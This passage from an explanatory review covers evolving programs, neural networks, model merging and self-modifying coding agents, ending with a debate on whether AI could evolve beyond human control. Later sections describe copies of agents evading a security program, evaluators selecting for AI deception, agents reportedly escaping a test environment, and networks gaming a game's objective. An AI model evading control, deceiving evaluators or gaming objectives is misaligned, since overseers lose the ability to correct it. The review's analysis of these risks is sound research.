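The eventual solution descended from a random program that AutoDoG added in generation 91 because a child failed the clone test. Its descendants replaced the other groups, so most of what the population had evolved in its first 90 generations was probably lost. Around generation 140, these descendants split into two groups. Genomes in one stayed at about 100 genes, while those in the other, which produced the solution, slowly grew to almost 200. This is reasonable evidence that reproduction methods evolved, but weaker evidence that their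 evolution improved the search. Spector and colleagues call the comparison anecdotal.

A plausible cause of the instability is that AutoDoG selects a program for its own test results, while a good method of reproduction improves only the results of its descendants. A program can therefore become a parent many times even though its children are useless. The same genome also has to both solve the problem and build children, so a change that helps with one can break the other. Lack of space, which held back the copiers in the Z80 soup, is a less likely cause here, because Spector simplified one evolved solution to the text problem from a size of 231 to 11.

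### Catching up with ordinary genetic programming

By 2017 the results were much better, partly because researchers had supplied ready-made operators for crossover and mutation. A program could call these and choose how often to apply them, instead of having to build its own from instructions that edit single genes. The researchers also favoured younger lineages as parents and introduced "decay", the random deletion of genes from every child. At the usual decay rate of 10 percent, a lineage that added nothing would shrink from 100 genes to about 12 in 20 generations. Programs therefore had to add new code to survive, and that code could come only from their own reproduction methods.

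With these changes, 15 of 20 runs solved the text problem within 300 generations, and Spector says the system rivals ordinary genetic programming. With only 20 runs, though, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53 to 89 percent, and ordinary genetic programming had reached about 95 percent at its best.

Autoconstruction also solved the String Differences problem three times, after ordinary genetic programming had failed in many attempts. The first solution built its children by adding random genes at a rate of about 9.2 percent, almost enough to make up for the decay. When the researchers gave ordinary genetic programming a similar method of addition and deletion, it solved the problem once. This is the best evidence that autoconstruction can discover something useful about how to search, although people had supplied the operator and the program had only found how to use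 it.

### Did recombination between parents evolve?

Programs in these systems could evolve recombination, but there is no good evidence that selection favoured it. Spector and colleagues suggest only that recombination with other groups "perhaps" influenced the split in AutoDoG's winning lineage. Their edit distances could not show whether it did, because code from a mate and random code can change a genome by the same amount. Detecting recombination would require tracing each gene to its source, and showing that it helped would require comparing these runs with ones in which programs could not read a mate's genome.

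Later work on ordinary genetic programming suggests that there may have been little benefit to find. Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018), in *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*, tested a mutation method that adds random genes at a rate of 9 percent and then deletes genes from the enlarged genome at a slightly lower rate, so that on average it deletes as many as it added. It resembles the method in the first String Differences solution and uses no crossover. The standard operators they compared it with used crossover for 70 percent of children. The results for the text problem, alongside those for autoconstruction, are as follows:

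| Method | Crossover | Runs that solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDoG, 2016 | Programs could build their own | 5–10% |
| Autoconstruction, 2017 | Programs could call a ready-made operator | 75% (15 of 20) |
| Ordinary, standard operators | Built in | 58% |
| Ordinary, addition and deletion | None | 87% |
| Ordinary, frequent replacement of genes | None | 92% |

Across 25 problems, addition and deletion did significantly better than the standard operators on nine and significantly worse on none. The methods without crossover also mutated genes much more often, so this comparison alone doesn't show that crossover was useless. But Helmuth and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which mutation alone, at the old low rate, did about as well as the standard mixture with crossover. If crossover adds so little, selection is unlikely to favour programs that evolve it.

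In the yeast experiments, by contrast, recombination clearly sped up adaptation. Yeast cells of the same species have matching genes in matching places, so an exchanged gene still works. But two Push programs may solve the same test cases in unrelated ways, and a piece of one may do nothing useful in the other.

### Barricelli's numbers

The earliest claim that recombination arose in a computer dates from the 1950s. Nils Aall Barricelli, a mathematician working at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, filled a row of up to 512 cells with whole numbers and regarded each one as a gene. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system and explain its rules in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence*.

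In each generation, a number *n* copies itself *n* cells to the right, or to the left if it is negative. If that cell already held another number *m*, then *n* also makes a copy *m* cells from where it started. This repeats until *n* reaches a cell that was empty or one it has already reached. For example, a 5 in cell 10 copies itself to cell 15. If cell 15 held −3, the 5 also copies itself to cell 7. The old row then disappears, so a number on its own only moves, and it can multiply only if it reaches a cell that held another number.

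When different numbers land in the same cell, the simplest rule deletes both. Other rules combine them into a new number, such as their sum, which serves as a mutation.

Barricelli started with random rows and obtained groups of numbers that spread together as a repeating pattern, such as 5, −3, 1, −3, an empty cell, −3, 1. He called these groups symbioorganisms and reported that they repaired damage, were harmed by parasites and exchanged numbers by crossover. He believed that sex in living things had begun in a similar way, when independent genes joined into primitive chromosomes.

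Ashford and colleagues confirmed that organised patterns emerge, but they did not retest crossover. They counted numbers and collisions and measured how orderly the rows became, but they did not follow individual patterns over time, so they could not tell whether two patterns had exchanged parts. They also note that Barricelli lacked the resources to verify his claims rigorously. His crossover is therefore a reported observation, like Ray's "ad hoc sexuality" in Tierra, and nobody has measured how often it occurred or whether it helped.

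Barricelli's larger experiments usually ended with one simple pattern filling the whole row. He reported two remedies: using different collision rules in different parts of the row, and running several rows that occasionally exchanged segments. The second resembles the sparse mixing between groups that helped in the Z80 soup. In another experiment, patterns competing for the same place played a simple game, using strategies encoded in their numbers, and only the winner could reproduce. Their play improved over the generations.

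Ashford and colleagues also tried rules closer to the chemistry of DNA, which Barricelli had proposed but apparently never tested. Strings of four letters could grow, pair with complementary strings, merge where they overlapped and split apart. In 50 runs of 400 cycles, repeated sequences of six to eight letters became common in many runs, but rarely when strings could only grow. This shows that strings copy information by pairing and splitting. The researchers left the breaking and rejoining of strands, which would be closer to biological recombination, for future work.

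### Loops that pass on genes

Nicolas Oros and Chrystopher Nehaniv deliberately built gene exchange into Sexyloop, a cellular automaton they presented in 2007. It contains self-reproducing loops, which are closed paths around which a sequence of genes circulates. The genes direct the growth of an arm that bends round to form a new loop. In Sexyloop's predecessor, Hiroki Sayama's Evoloop, collisions between loops could mutate their genes. Oros and Nehaniv added rules that let a loop transfer some of its genes into another, much as bacteria pass DNA to one another through direct contact.

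These loops carry their own construction instructions, so they resemble von Neumann's machine more closely than Barricelli's numbers do. However, their ability to transfer genes came from the grid's rules, so Sexyloop can show how transfer affects evolution but not how transfer might begin.

### Neural networks that output their own weights

A quine is a program that prints its own code. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, so a network could describe itself by outputting all of them. Oscar Chang and Hod Lipson built the neural network equivalent of a quine in 2018.

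Chang and Lipson designed a network that receives the position of one of its own weights as input and outputs a single number, its estimate of that weight. It estimates one weight at a time because a network cannot have a separate output for each of its weights. Every output would need at least one weight leading to it, and the rest of the network would need more. With ten units in the last hidden layer, 1,000 outputs would already require 10,000 weights.

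Training is awkward because each adjustment to the network's weights also changes the correct answers. A network whose weights are all zero is a trivial solution, because it always outputs zero and so describes itself perfectly.

Chang and Lipson then trained a network to describe itself and recognise handwritten digits at the same time. They found that training tended to improve digit recognition while making self-copying worse, and compared this to the trade-off between reproduction and other activities in living things. The two goals conflict because both abilities use the same weights, so a change that helps the network recognise digits can spoil its description of itself.

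The networks that predict their own weights did not evolve. Schmidgall (2021) objects in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* that they are hardly self-replicators, because something else has to train them and put the predicted weights into a new network. Training also rewards the networks for describing themselves exactly, which leaves no source of inherited variation.

### Programs that must learn to copy themselves

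Schmidgall tried to include the missing machinery in the replicator. Each program reads its own source code into memory and trains a small neural network to write out that code one character at a time. Once the network reproduces the code perfectly, the program saves it as a new file and runs it. The new program then trains its own network from random weights. The source code is therefore the genome, and the weights are not inherited.

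To let the programs evolve, Schmidgall made each one produce two offspring with random changes to four settings: how fast the network learned, how many hidden units it had, and how many extra inputs and outputs it used. At most 16 programs could run at once, and when a new one exceeded the limit, a supervising program stopped the oldest. Programs that learned faster could reproduce sooner, but no score determined which ones survived.

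The first programs needed 175 seconds on average to copy themselves. Over 500 programs, the average fell to 41 seconds. The learning rate rose from 0.001 to about 0.015, and the average number of hidden units rose from 16 to 31.

Selection clearly worked, but on a task the programs did not need. Schmidgall acknowledges that a computer can copy a file instantly, and each program already had its own code in memory. The neural network survived because only the four settings could mutate. If the rest of the code could also have mutated, a mutant that skipped the training and copied the file directly would have reproduced far faster. Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes in much the same way once it no longer needed them.

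In *Evolutionary self-replication as a mechanism for producing artificial intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) built the copying into the environment. Small neural networks lived in a row of cells, and at each time step a network had some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. The researchers gave no reward for good performance, but a network died if it failed at its task, so competent networks lived longer and left more copies.

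In one task, a network had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The first 200 networks survived for about 100 time steps on average. Some time after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants took over the row. In other tasks, networks evolved to stay alive in ways the researchers had not expected. In the video game Space Invaders, where winning ended the game and so counted as death, they shot every alien but one and then dodged its fire.

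Built-in copying removed the conflict that Chang and Lipson had found, because a network needed none of its weights to reproduce. It also meant that reproduction could not evolve, so every network had a single parent and no mutation could introduce reproduction with two parents.

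## Breeding and merging AI models under human selection

Unlike Schmidgall and Hays, most researchers who evolve neural networks and AI agents select them by a score. A program outside the population tests each candidate on a task that people chose, then picks the parents. This is a breeder setting, like autoconstructive evolution, but here the program usually makes the offspring too. It can combine two parents whenever the researchers want, but the offspring do not always work.

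### Why two good networks can have a useless child

A small network with one input, *x*, and two hidden units shows the problem. Each unit multiplies *x* by its incoming weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

| | Unit 1 (in, out) | Unit 2 (in, out) | What the network computes |
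|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | *x* |
| Network B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | *x* |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 from A, unit 2 from B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2*x* if *x* is positive, otherwise 0 |
| Unit 1 from B, unit 2 from A | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 2*x* if *x* is negative, otherwise 0 |

In network A, the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Both parents work perfectly, but their weights cancel out when averaged, and swapping their first units gives each child two copies of one unit and none of the other.

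Larger networks have far more possible orders for their hidden units. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained separately from random weights are very unlikely to end up with the same order. Avida's crossover avoids this mismatch by swapping matching code between relatives.

### Merging models with a common ancestor

Many language models are relatives too. A company publishes a base model, and other people fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of examples. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a hidden unit keeps roughly the same function in all the base model's descendants. Their weights can then be combined position by position:

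θ_new = θ_base + λ₁(θ₁ − θ_base) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ_base)

Here θ stands for a model's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ scale each descendant's changes to them. If a weight of 0.50 rose to 0.56 in one descendant and fell to 0.48 in the other, setting both λs to 0.5 gives a merged weight of 0.52.

People at first chose such settings by trial and error. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI automated the search in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). To make a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, they merged three models fine-tuned from the base model Mistral-7B, one for Japanese and two for maths in English. For each of the three, the search adjusted what share of its changes to Mistral-7B to keep and how strongly to apply them. An evolutionary algorithm tried 1,000 combinations of these settings and scored each merged model on 1,069 problems.

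A second method left the weights alone and evolved a path through the layers of two models, so that text could pass through most of one model and then through some layers of the other. These are the results on 250 separate problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6% |
| The two maths models | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| Best of three merges without a search | 35.2% |
| Best single model after fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
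| Evolved path through layers | 36.4% |
| Evolved mixture of weights | 52.0% |
| Both methods together | 55.2% |

An answer counted only if its reasoning was in Japanese, so some of the improvement came from getting a model that could already do the maths to write in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues found this when they examined individual answers from a larger merged model.

The search mattered more than the merging, since the other two merges made without a search scored 4.4 percent and zero. Only the merging recipe, a set of six numbers, evolved. The three source models stayed the same throughout, and no merged model became a parent during the search for weights. The search also does not have to be evolutionary. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings to try next, gives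 competitive merges with far fewer tests.

Models with a common ancestor do not always merge well. Akiba and colleagues found that their method for joining layers failed if one of the models had been fine-tuned for much longer. They suspect that longer fine-tuning reorders the model's internal signals, which would be the same problem as in the two-unit example.

### Choosing partners and cutting points

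In a later Sakana AI system, called M2N2, merged models do become parents. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, keep an archive of models and produce each new one as follows:

1. The system picks the first parent according to its score. Each test example offers a limited reward, which all the models that solve it have to share, so a model gains most from examples that few others can solve.
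2. It picks the second parent by its "attraction" to the first. This counts only the examples on which the second parent does better, and again gives more weight to those that few models solve.
3. It picks a random point in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio. If the child gets 70 percent of parent A and 30 percent of parent B before that point, it gets the reverse after it.
4. If the child scores better than the worst model in the archive, it joins the archive.

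For example, suppose model A solves problems 1 to 3, model B solves 1 to 4, and model C solves 4 and 5. B solves one problem that A doesn't, problem 4. Two models solve that problem, so B's attraction for A is ½. C also solves problem 4, which adds ½, and it is the only model that solves problem 5, which adds 1, for a total of 1½. C is therefore three times as attractive to A as B is, although it solves half as many problems.

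Abrantes and colleagues tested the parts of this method by merging a maths model with a model trained to act as an agent, for instance by shopping on a simulated website. Both descend from Llama 2. The scores for the merges are averages over three runs:

| Model or method | Maths | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
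| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without the split point | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| Evolved mixing ratio for each layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

Abrantes and colleagues say that attraction and the split point are both crucial. This experiment doesn't support that claim for attraction, because the gain of half a point is smaller than the usual variation between runs. The split point added 2.3 points, which is stronger evidence but still comes from only three runs. Both helped more clearly in an experiment that the researchers ran ten times, in which they merged two small networks that recognised different handwritten digits.

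The merged model also lost almost half of the maths parent's ability. Sending each question to whichever parent was better at it would have given an average score of 81.6. Merging avoids running two models, but here the merged model was not better than both parents at anything they could do.

Another experiment started from random networks. At first, an ordinary genetic algorithm did better with crossover than without it, but the version with crossover later got stuck on a worse solution because crossover had made the networks too similar. M2N2 did better than either version, which suggests that sharing rewards preserved the variety that crossover needs. After the two-unit example, it seems surprising that crossover worked at all with random networks. It probably worked because a few early networks soon became the ancestors of all the others, so their hidden units were in matching positions.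 Abrantes and colleagues suggest that models that keep merging will stay compatible, since a model that drifted too far would leave no working offspring, but they haven't tested this.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent usually consists of a language model and ordinary code, often called a harness, which contains the model's instructions, its tools and the steps it follows. Researchers can evolve the harness without changing the model's weights, treating the harness as the genome and using a language model to edit it. In mutation, as *EvoMaestro* (2026) defines it, the language model reads one program and proposes an edit. In crossover, it reads two or more and combines their ideas. These edits are deliberate, whereas a mutation in Tierra or Avida is random.

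In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used mutation alone. They started with one simple coding agent and kept an archive of its descendants. In each round, a fixed program picked a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent studied records of its failures, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The resulting child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

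After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The improvements were mostly better editing tools and ways of working, such as making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the evolution, the original harness solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent.

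Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler versions. In one, they always edited the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive, so a bad edit held back everything that came after it. In the other, the original agent made all the edits, and progress soon slowed. This suggests that the evolved agents were better than the original at producing offspring as well as at solving tasks.

But a high score is only an indirect sign of a good parent, as it was in AutoDoG. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which addresses this problem by judging an agent partly by how well its descendants perform.

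### Sharing experience between lineages

When each agent has only one parent, a good tool that appears in one lineage cannot reach another, just as a useful mutation cannot spread between lineages of asexual yeast. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *Group-Evolving Agents* by picking two parents at a time and pooling their records, which included past code changes and a failed attempt at a task. Each parent read the whole pool and then rewrote its own code.

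Weng and colleagues compared group evolution with isolated lineages that produced the same number of agents. The best group-evolved agent had eight of nine useful tools. The best agent from the isolated lineages had five, because the other four had appeared in different branches and never reached it. Weng and colleagues also planted bugs in some agents. Agents could use a healthy partner to repair these bugs, much as cells use intact DNA to repair a broken chromosome. Repairs took 1.4 rounds on average with a partner and 5 rounds without one.

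Two later systems use more of the population's history. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of edit to the Huxley-Gödel Machine. One is based on comparing an agent's attempts at different tasks. The other, cross-lineage hybridization, is based on comparing the agent's attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. Suppose a task needs eight parts of the harness to work and one of them is faulty. From the failure alone, any of the eight could be at fault. If another agent solves the task and shares six of those parts, the fault must be in one of the other two.

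Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, go further and compare all the earlier agents that have tried a task. In one case, ten of the 17 agents had submitted an empty answer, so the next agent got a check that it had produced an answer and a way to try again if it hadn't.

Each of these systems did better than the one its designers compared it with:

| System | Compared with | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
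|---|---|---|---|
| Group-Evolving Agents | Isolated lineages | 71.0% against 56.7% | 88.3% against 68.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 78.3% against 73.3% | 93.2% against 77.9% |
| Yan and colleagues' system | Group-Evolving Agents | 72.1% against 68.9% | 96.7% against 90.8% |

The figures can be compared only within a row, because the researchers used different language models and sets of tasks. Weng and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, with or without sharing. Yan and colleagues' method performed better than group evolution and used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), 36 percent fewer on SWE-bench and 59 percent fewer on Polyglot.

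Yan and colleagues also provide the best evidence that such differences are not due to luck, because they repeated the evolution twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. On the tasks used during evolution, their worst run beat the best run of group evolution on both benchmarks. Weng and colleagues report one score per method, and their system also favoured unusual agents as parents, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

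In most of these cases, lineages share information about how their agents behaved. Liu and colleagues say they do not splice one agent's files into another. The child inherits its code from one parent, which has learned from an agent in another lineage. Group evolution is closer to recombination because the pool includes code changes, which an agent can copy. *HarnessBank* (2026) recombines whole harnesses from a "gene bank" of good ones, and *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) sometimes asks a language model to combine two programs.

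### Would a random partner do as well?

A system may do better with crossover even if the second parent contributes nothing useful, because crossover makes large changes to a genome, and these can help a population that is stuck. In *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* (1995), Jones proposed a test for this, which researchers call the headless chicken test. The experimenter reruns the search but replaces one of the two parents with a new random individual at each crossover. If the search does just as well, crossover was only acting as a large mutation.

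The results vary with the type of genome. In genetic programming with tree-shaped programs, random partners did as well as real ones or better. This agrees with Helmuth and colleagues' finding that evolving Push programs did well without crossover. In *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011), real partners did better on both tasks, though crossover had already looked useful on those tasks.

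For a language model, the equivalent test would replace the second parent with a random or unrelated program, keeping the instructions and number of attempts the same. Otherwise, the model might do better simply because a second program made it try something different. None of the studies of merging and self-modifying agents described above reports this test, but several include a similar one.

Akiba and colleagues added unrelated models to their merge, such as ones fine-tuned for German or biomedicine. The score fell from 50.0 to 46.8 percent with one unrelated model and to 40.8 percent with eight. The useful partners were still in the merge, but the result makes it unlikely that just any extra material would help. It is also hard to see how a model could learn to do maths in Japanese from random weights. Together, these points make a strong case that the partner's content matters in merging.

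When Liu and colleagues removed cross-lineage comparison from their system, its Polyglot score fell from 93.2 to 74.6 percent. The result is less reliable than the size of the drop suggests. Without cross-lineage comparison, the system scored about three points lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, even though it had one more kind of edit. The main runs also produced only 24 new agents each, so a few lucky edits could change the score a lot. *EvoOtter* (2026), which evolves tests that reproduce software bugs, reports that performance fell by more than 10 percent without crossover. Removing crossover shows that the step was useful, but not that it needed a real second parent.

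Yan and colleagues came closest to separating these explanations. In one version of their system, a language model did the same extra analysis but saw only the selected parents' records. In another, it summarised every agent's record separately without comparing them. On Polyglot, both versions ended with scores between 90.0 and 93.3 percent on the tasks used for evolution, while every version that compared agents across the population ended at 98.3 percent or above. Neither the extra analysis nor the additional records were enough to reach the higher scores, so the comparison itself seems to matter. Replacing the other agents' records with records from an unrelated population would test this more directly.

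### Programs that fight in Core War

Language models can also drive evolution without any exchange between lineages. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write new programs and edit existing ones for Core War, the battle game that inspired Coreworld. The model never combined two programs.

In the first experiment, the researchers evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat 89 percent of the human ones. Programs written without evolution, by sampling eight attempts and keeping the best, together beat only 22 percent. The comparison favours evolution, because each evolutionary run had 1,000 rounds of edits rather than eight attempts. The evolved programs were also specialists, each able to beat or draw with only 28 percent of the human programs on average.

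In the second experiment, each new champion joined the opponents that the next one had to beat. Over successive rounds, the champions became better at beating human-written programs they had not faced before. Kumar and colleagues named the system after the Red Queen hypothesis, but it tests only adaptation to constantly changing opponents, not whether such opponents favour sexual reproduction.

Across 96 separate runs, champions also came to perform more alike against the human programs, although their code remained just as varied. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) points out that earlier studies had seen populations converge without showing whether selection or the language model's tendencies were responsible. Selection is the better explanation here, because a model that kept writing the same thing should have made the code more alike too. The convergence was weak, however, and appeared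 only when the researchers combined many runs.

Variety helped here, as it did in M2N2. The system grouped programs by how many threads they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best program in each group. When Kumar and colleagues kept only one program overall, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

### Better scores and better reproduction

Some Core War programs copy themselves around memory during a battle, which makes them harder to destroy. These copies disappear when the battle ends. The outer program saves the original source code and gives it to the language model to edit, so copying itself helps a program leave descendants only if the copies help it win.

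The main difference between these systems and Tierra or BFF is that an AI agent in an archive can't leave more descendants by copying itself faster or more reliably, because the outer program copies every file perfectly with almost no computation. Rising benchmark scores are good evidence that selection improved the agents' abilities, but they are not evidence that self-copying evolved.

Self-modifying agents are a partial exception. They write their own offspring's code, so their skill at reproduction can improve, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine rewards this by counting the success of an agent's descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions newer systems, including Hyperagents, in which the procedure for modifying agents can itself change. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that some systems have improved how they produce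 later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating improvement.

The researchers, by contrast, chose the number of parents. Weng and colleagues always used groups of two, and Liu and colleagues set the odds for each kind of edit in advance. To find out whether agents would evolve to exchange code, researchers would have to make the number of parents part of the inherited code, penalize agents for using a second parent, and let one-parent and two-parent agents compete. Misevic's experiment in Avida did this with a single instruction, but without the penalty.

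*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) asks whether coding agents can decide for themselves which changes to keep, without any test of how well the new versions perform. That would move part of the selection from the outer program to the agents.

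## Whether AI agents could evolve without a human breeder

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *PNAS* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal that people still decide which AI systems reproduce, and that current methods will not change this soon. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

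The dispute goes back to 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would act on AI systems and give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, answered that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners take more control of it. They argued that companies can select for obedience, so even ruthless market competition need not produce selfish AI.

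### Breeder and ecosystem settings

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call it a breeder setting when people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem setting, success depends on the environment, and people have less control. Tierra is one of their examples of an ecosystem.

According to the paper's abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, selfish replication in ecosystem settings "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation", even in very simple systems. The evidence for parasitism is good, since parasites soon appeared in both Tierra and Stringmol, but it is weaker for cheating in general. In the Z80 soup with energy, stealing stayed limited or spread widely depending on how the designers supplied the energy.

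Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also doubt that breeding would keep AI under control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control. AI developers, by contrast, select for intelligence, which could make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping. The announcement adds that an AI system could harm people without being more intelligent than they are, since even the simple rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

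### Why AI could evolve faster than living things

AI systems have faster ways to improve than living things, which mostly have to wait for useful mutations to arise by chance. One way is to pass on what they have learned. A child does not inherit its parents' knowledge of French, but an agent that works out how to use a tool can save the instructions and give them to its copies.

AI systems can also exchange plug-and-play components. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* mentions model merges and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this exchange to horizontal transfer in bacteria. The comparison fits some components better than others, because weights usually work only in models with a common ancestor, whereas the tools and working methods that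 evolved in the Darwin Gödel Machine also helped language models that were not used during its evolution.

Finally, AI systems can choose their own changes. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes how a language model might predict what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find and add suitable code.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to compare natural selection with these faster methods. In each generation, individuals choose action A or action B. Only one of the two succeeds, and only those who chose it reproduce. Suppose A succeeds in 90 percent of generations. A lineage whose members all chose A would die out the first time B succeeded, so the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 90 percent of members choose A. If A succeeds with probability *p* and a fraction *f* of the lineage chooses it, the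 lineage loses this much growth per generation compared with the best one:

*R* = *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If a lineage splits evenly between A and B, *R* is 0.37, so the best lineage grows about 1.45 times as fast on average. The best lineage would make up half the population after about 38 generations if it started as one individual in a million, or after about 75 if it started as one in a trillion. If no individual has the best behaviour at the start, selection alone cannot produce it.

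Inherited learning removes this dependence on rare individuals. If each generation learns enough to halve the gap between its own behaviour and the best behaviour, the evenly split lineage goes from 50 percent choosing A to 70, 80, 85 and then 87.5 percent. After these four generations, it has eliminated more than 99 percent of the loss.

Adaptation is faster still if agents generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. On the easiest problems, the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so increasing from 10 variants to 100 helps about as much as increasing from 1 to 10. On harder problems, the gain approaches a limit.

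This ranking holds only if learning is effective enough, and speed helps only if the agents measure the right thing. Lo and Zhao prove that when agents evaluate themselves against the wrong target, they approach it sooner if they generate more variants.

### Why partial control could backfire

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control. They argue that any imperfect control selects for systems that can escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says the control must be "absolute and complete".

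For example, suppose a million copies of an agent are running without permission, and 100 of them can evade a security program that removes 99.9 percent of the others. One sweep leaves the 100 evaders and about 1,000 others, so the evaders' share rises from 0.01 percent to 9 percent. If the population then grows back to a million in the same proportions, a second sweep leaves more than 90,000 copies, and 99 percent of them are evaders.

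This happens only if copies inherit the ability to evade the program. If the survivors were just lucky, each sweep would reduce the population without making the next sweep less effective. Even imperfect control is enough to eliminate a population if it keeps every type of copy, including the evaders, from leaving more than one successor on average. But the example shows why a control that works well at first may fail later.

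### Domesticated or feral

Boudry writes in the Human Progress article *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam unsupervised.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem because its agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, considers it domesticated because people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents become parents. Boudry is right that people control selection, but they have given up some control over variation because the agents write their own offspring's code.

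Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that nobody has central control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Even if a company selects for obedience, other people may select for engagement, the ability to evade filters or usefulness in attacks. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Countless farmers and dog owners produced medieval crops and dog breeds, often without intending to. Because breeders want different things, they may also be less likely to produce a single selfish type of AI. And if criminals breed AI for attacks, the harm comes from their aims, not from blind selection.

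This is a good argument that blind selection has not begun, but it does not show that people could stop a dangerous lineage. A single breeder can end a lineage by not copying it, but when there are a thousand breeders, each can stop only their own copies. A more practical test for a feral lineage is whether it would continue if the owners of the computers it runs on wanted it to stop. By this test, a computer virus might be feral, but a hobbyist's modified model would not be.

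Boudry also denies that greater intelligence brings a desire to escape. After decades of selection for skill, chess programs far surpass the best human players but are no harder to control. They are a useful counterexample to the idea that ability alone creates a drive for power. They are less reassuring about AI agents, which can write and run software rather than only choose moves.

Another disagreement concerns deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say that AI models already show deceptive abilities, which make it harder to tell which models are safe. Boudry thinks such behaviour mostly comes from models continuing the kind of story their instructions set up. Deception would evolve only if deceptive agents left more descendants than honest ones over many generations, but companies retrain models to remove it.

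*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a reason to worry about deception even with human breeders. In its model, AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing each one gets. If deceiving the evaluators gets a system more computing than its real abilities alone would, selection favours both ability and deception. Retraining can remove only the deception that evaluators notice, so breeders could select for deception unintentionally. Harris suggests allocating computing by objective tests instead of human judgement.

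A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* pointed out that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can act against their developers' wishes, but not that they evolved to do so. That would require some agents to leave more descendants than others because of inherited traits.

Boudry expects some AI systems to become feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them deliberately, and thinks they would be hard to eradicate. But he expects a lasting arms race, as with computer viruses, which have not caused a catastrophe in decades. The comparison is only partly reassuring because an AI agent could alter its own code, as some viruses can, and also study the defences against it and redesign itself.

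### The argument from precaution

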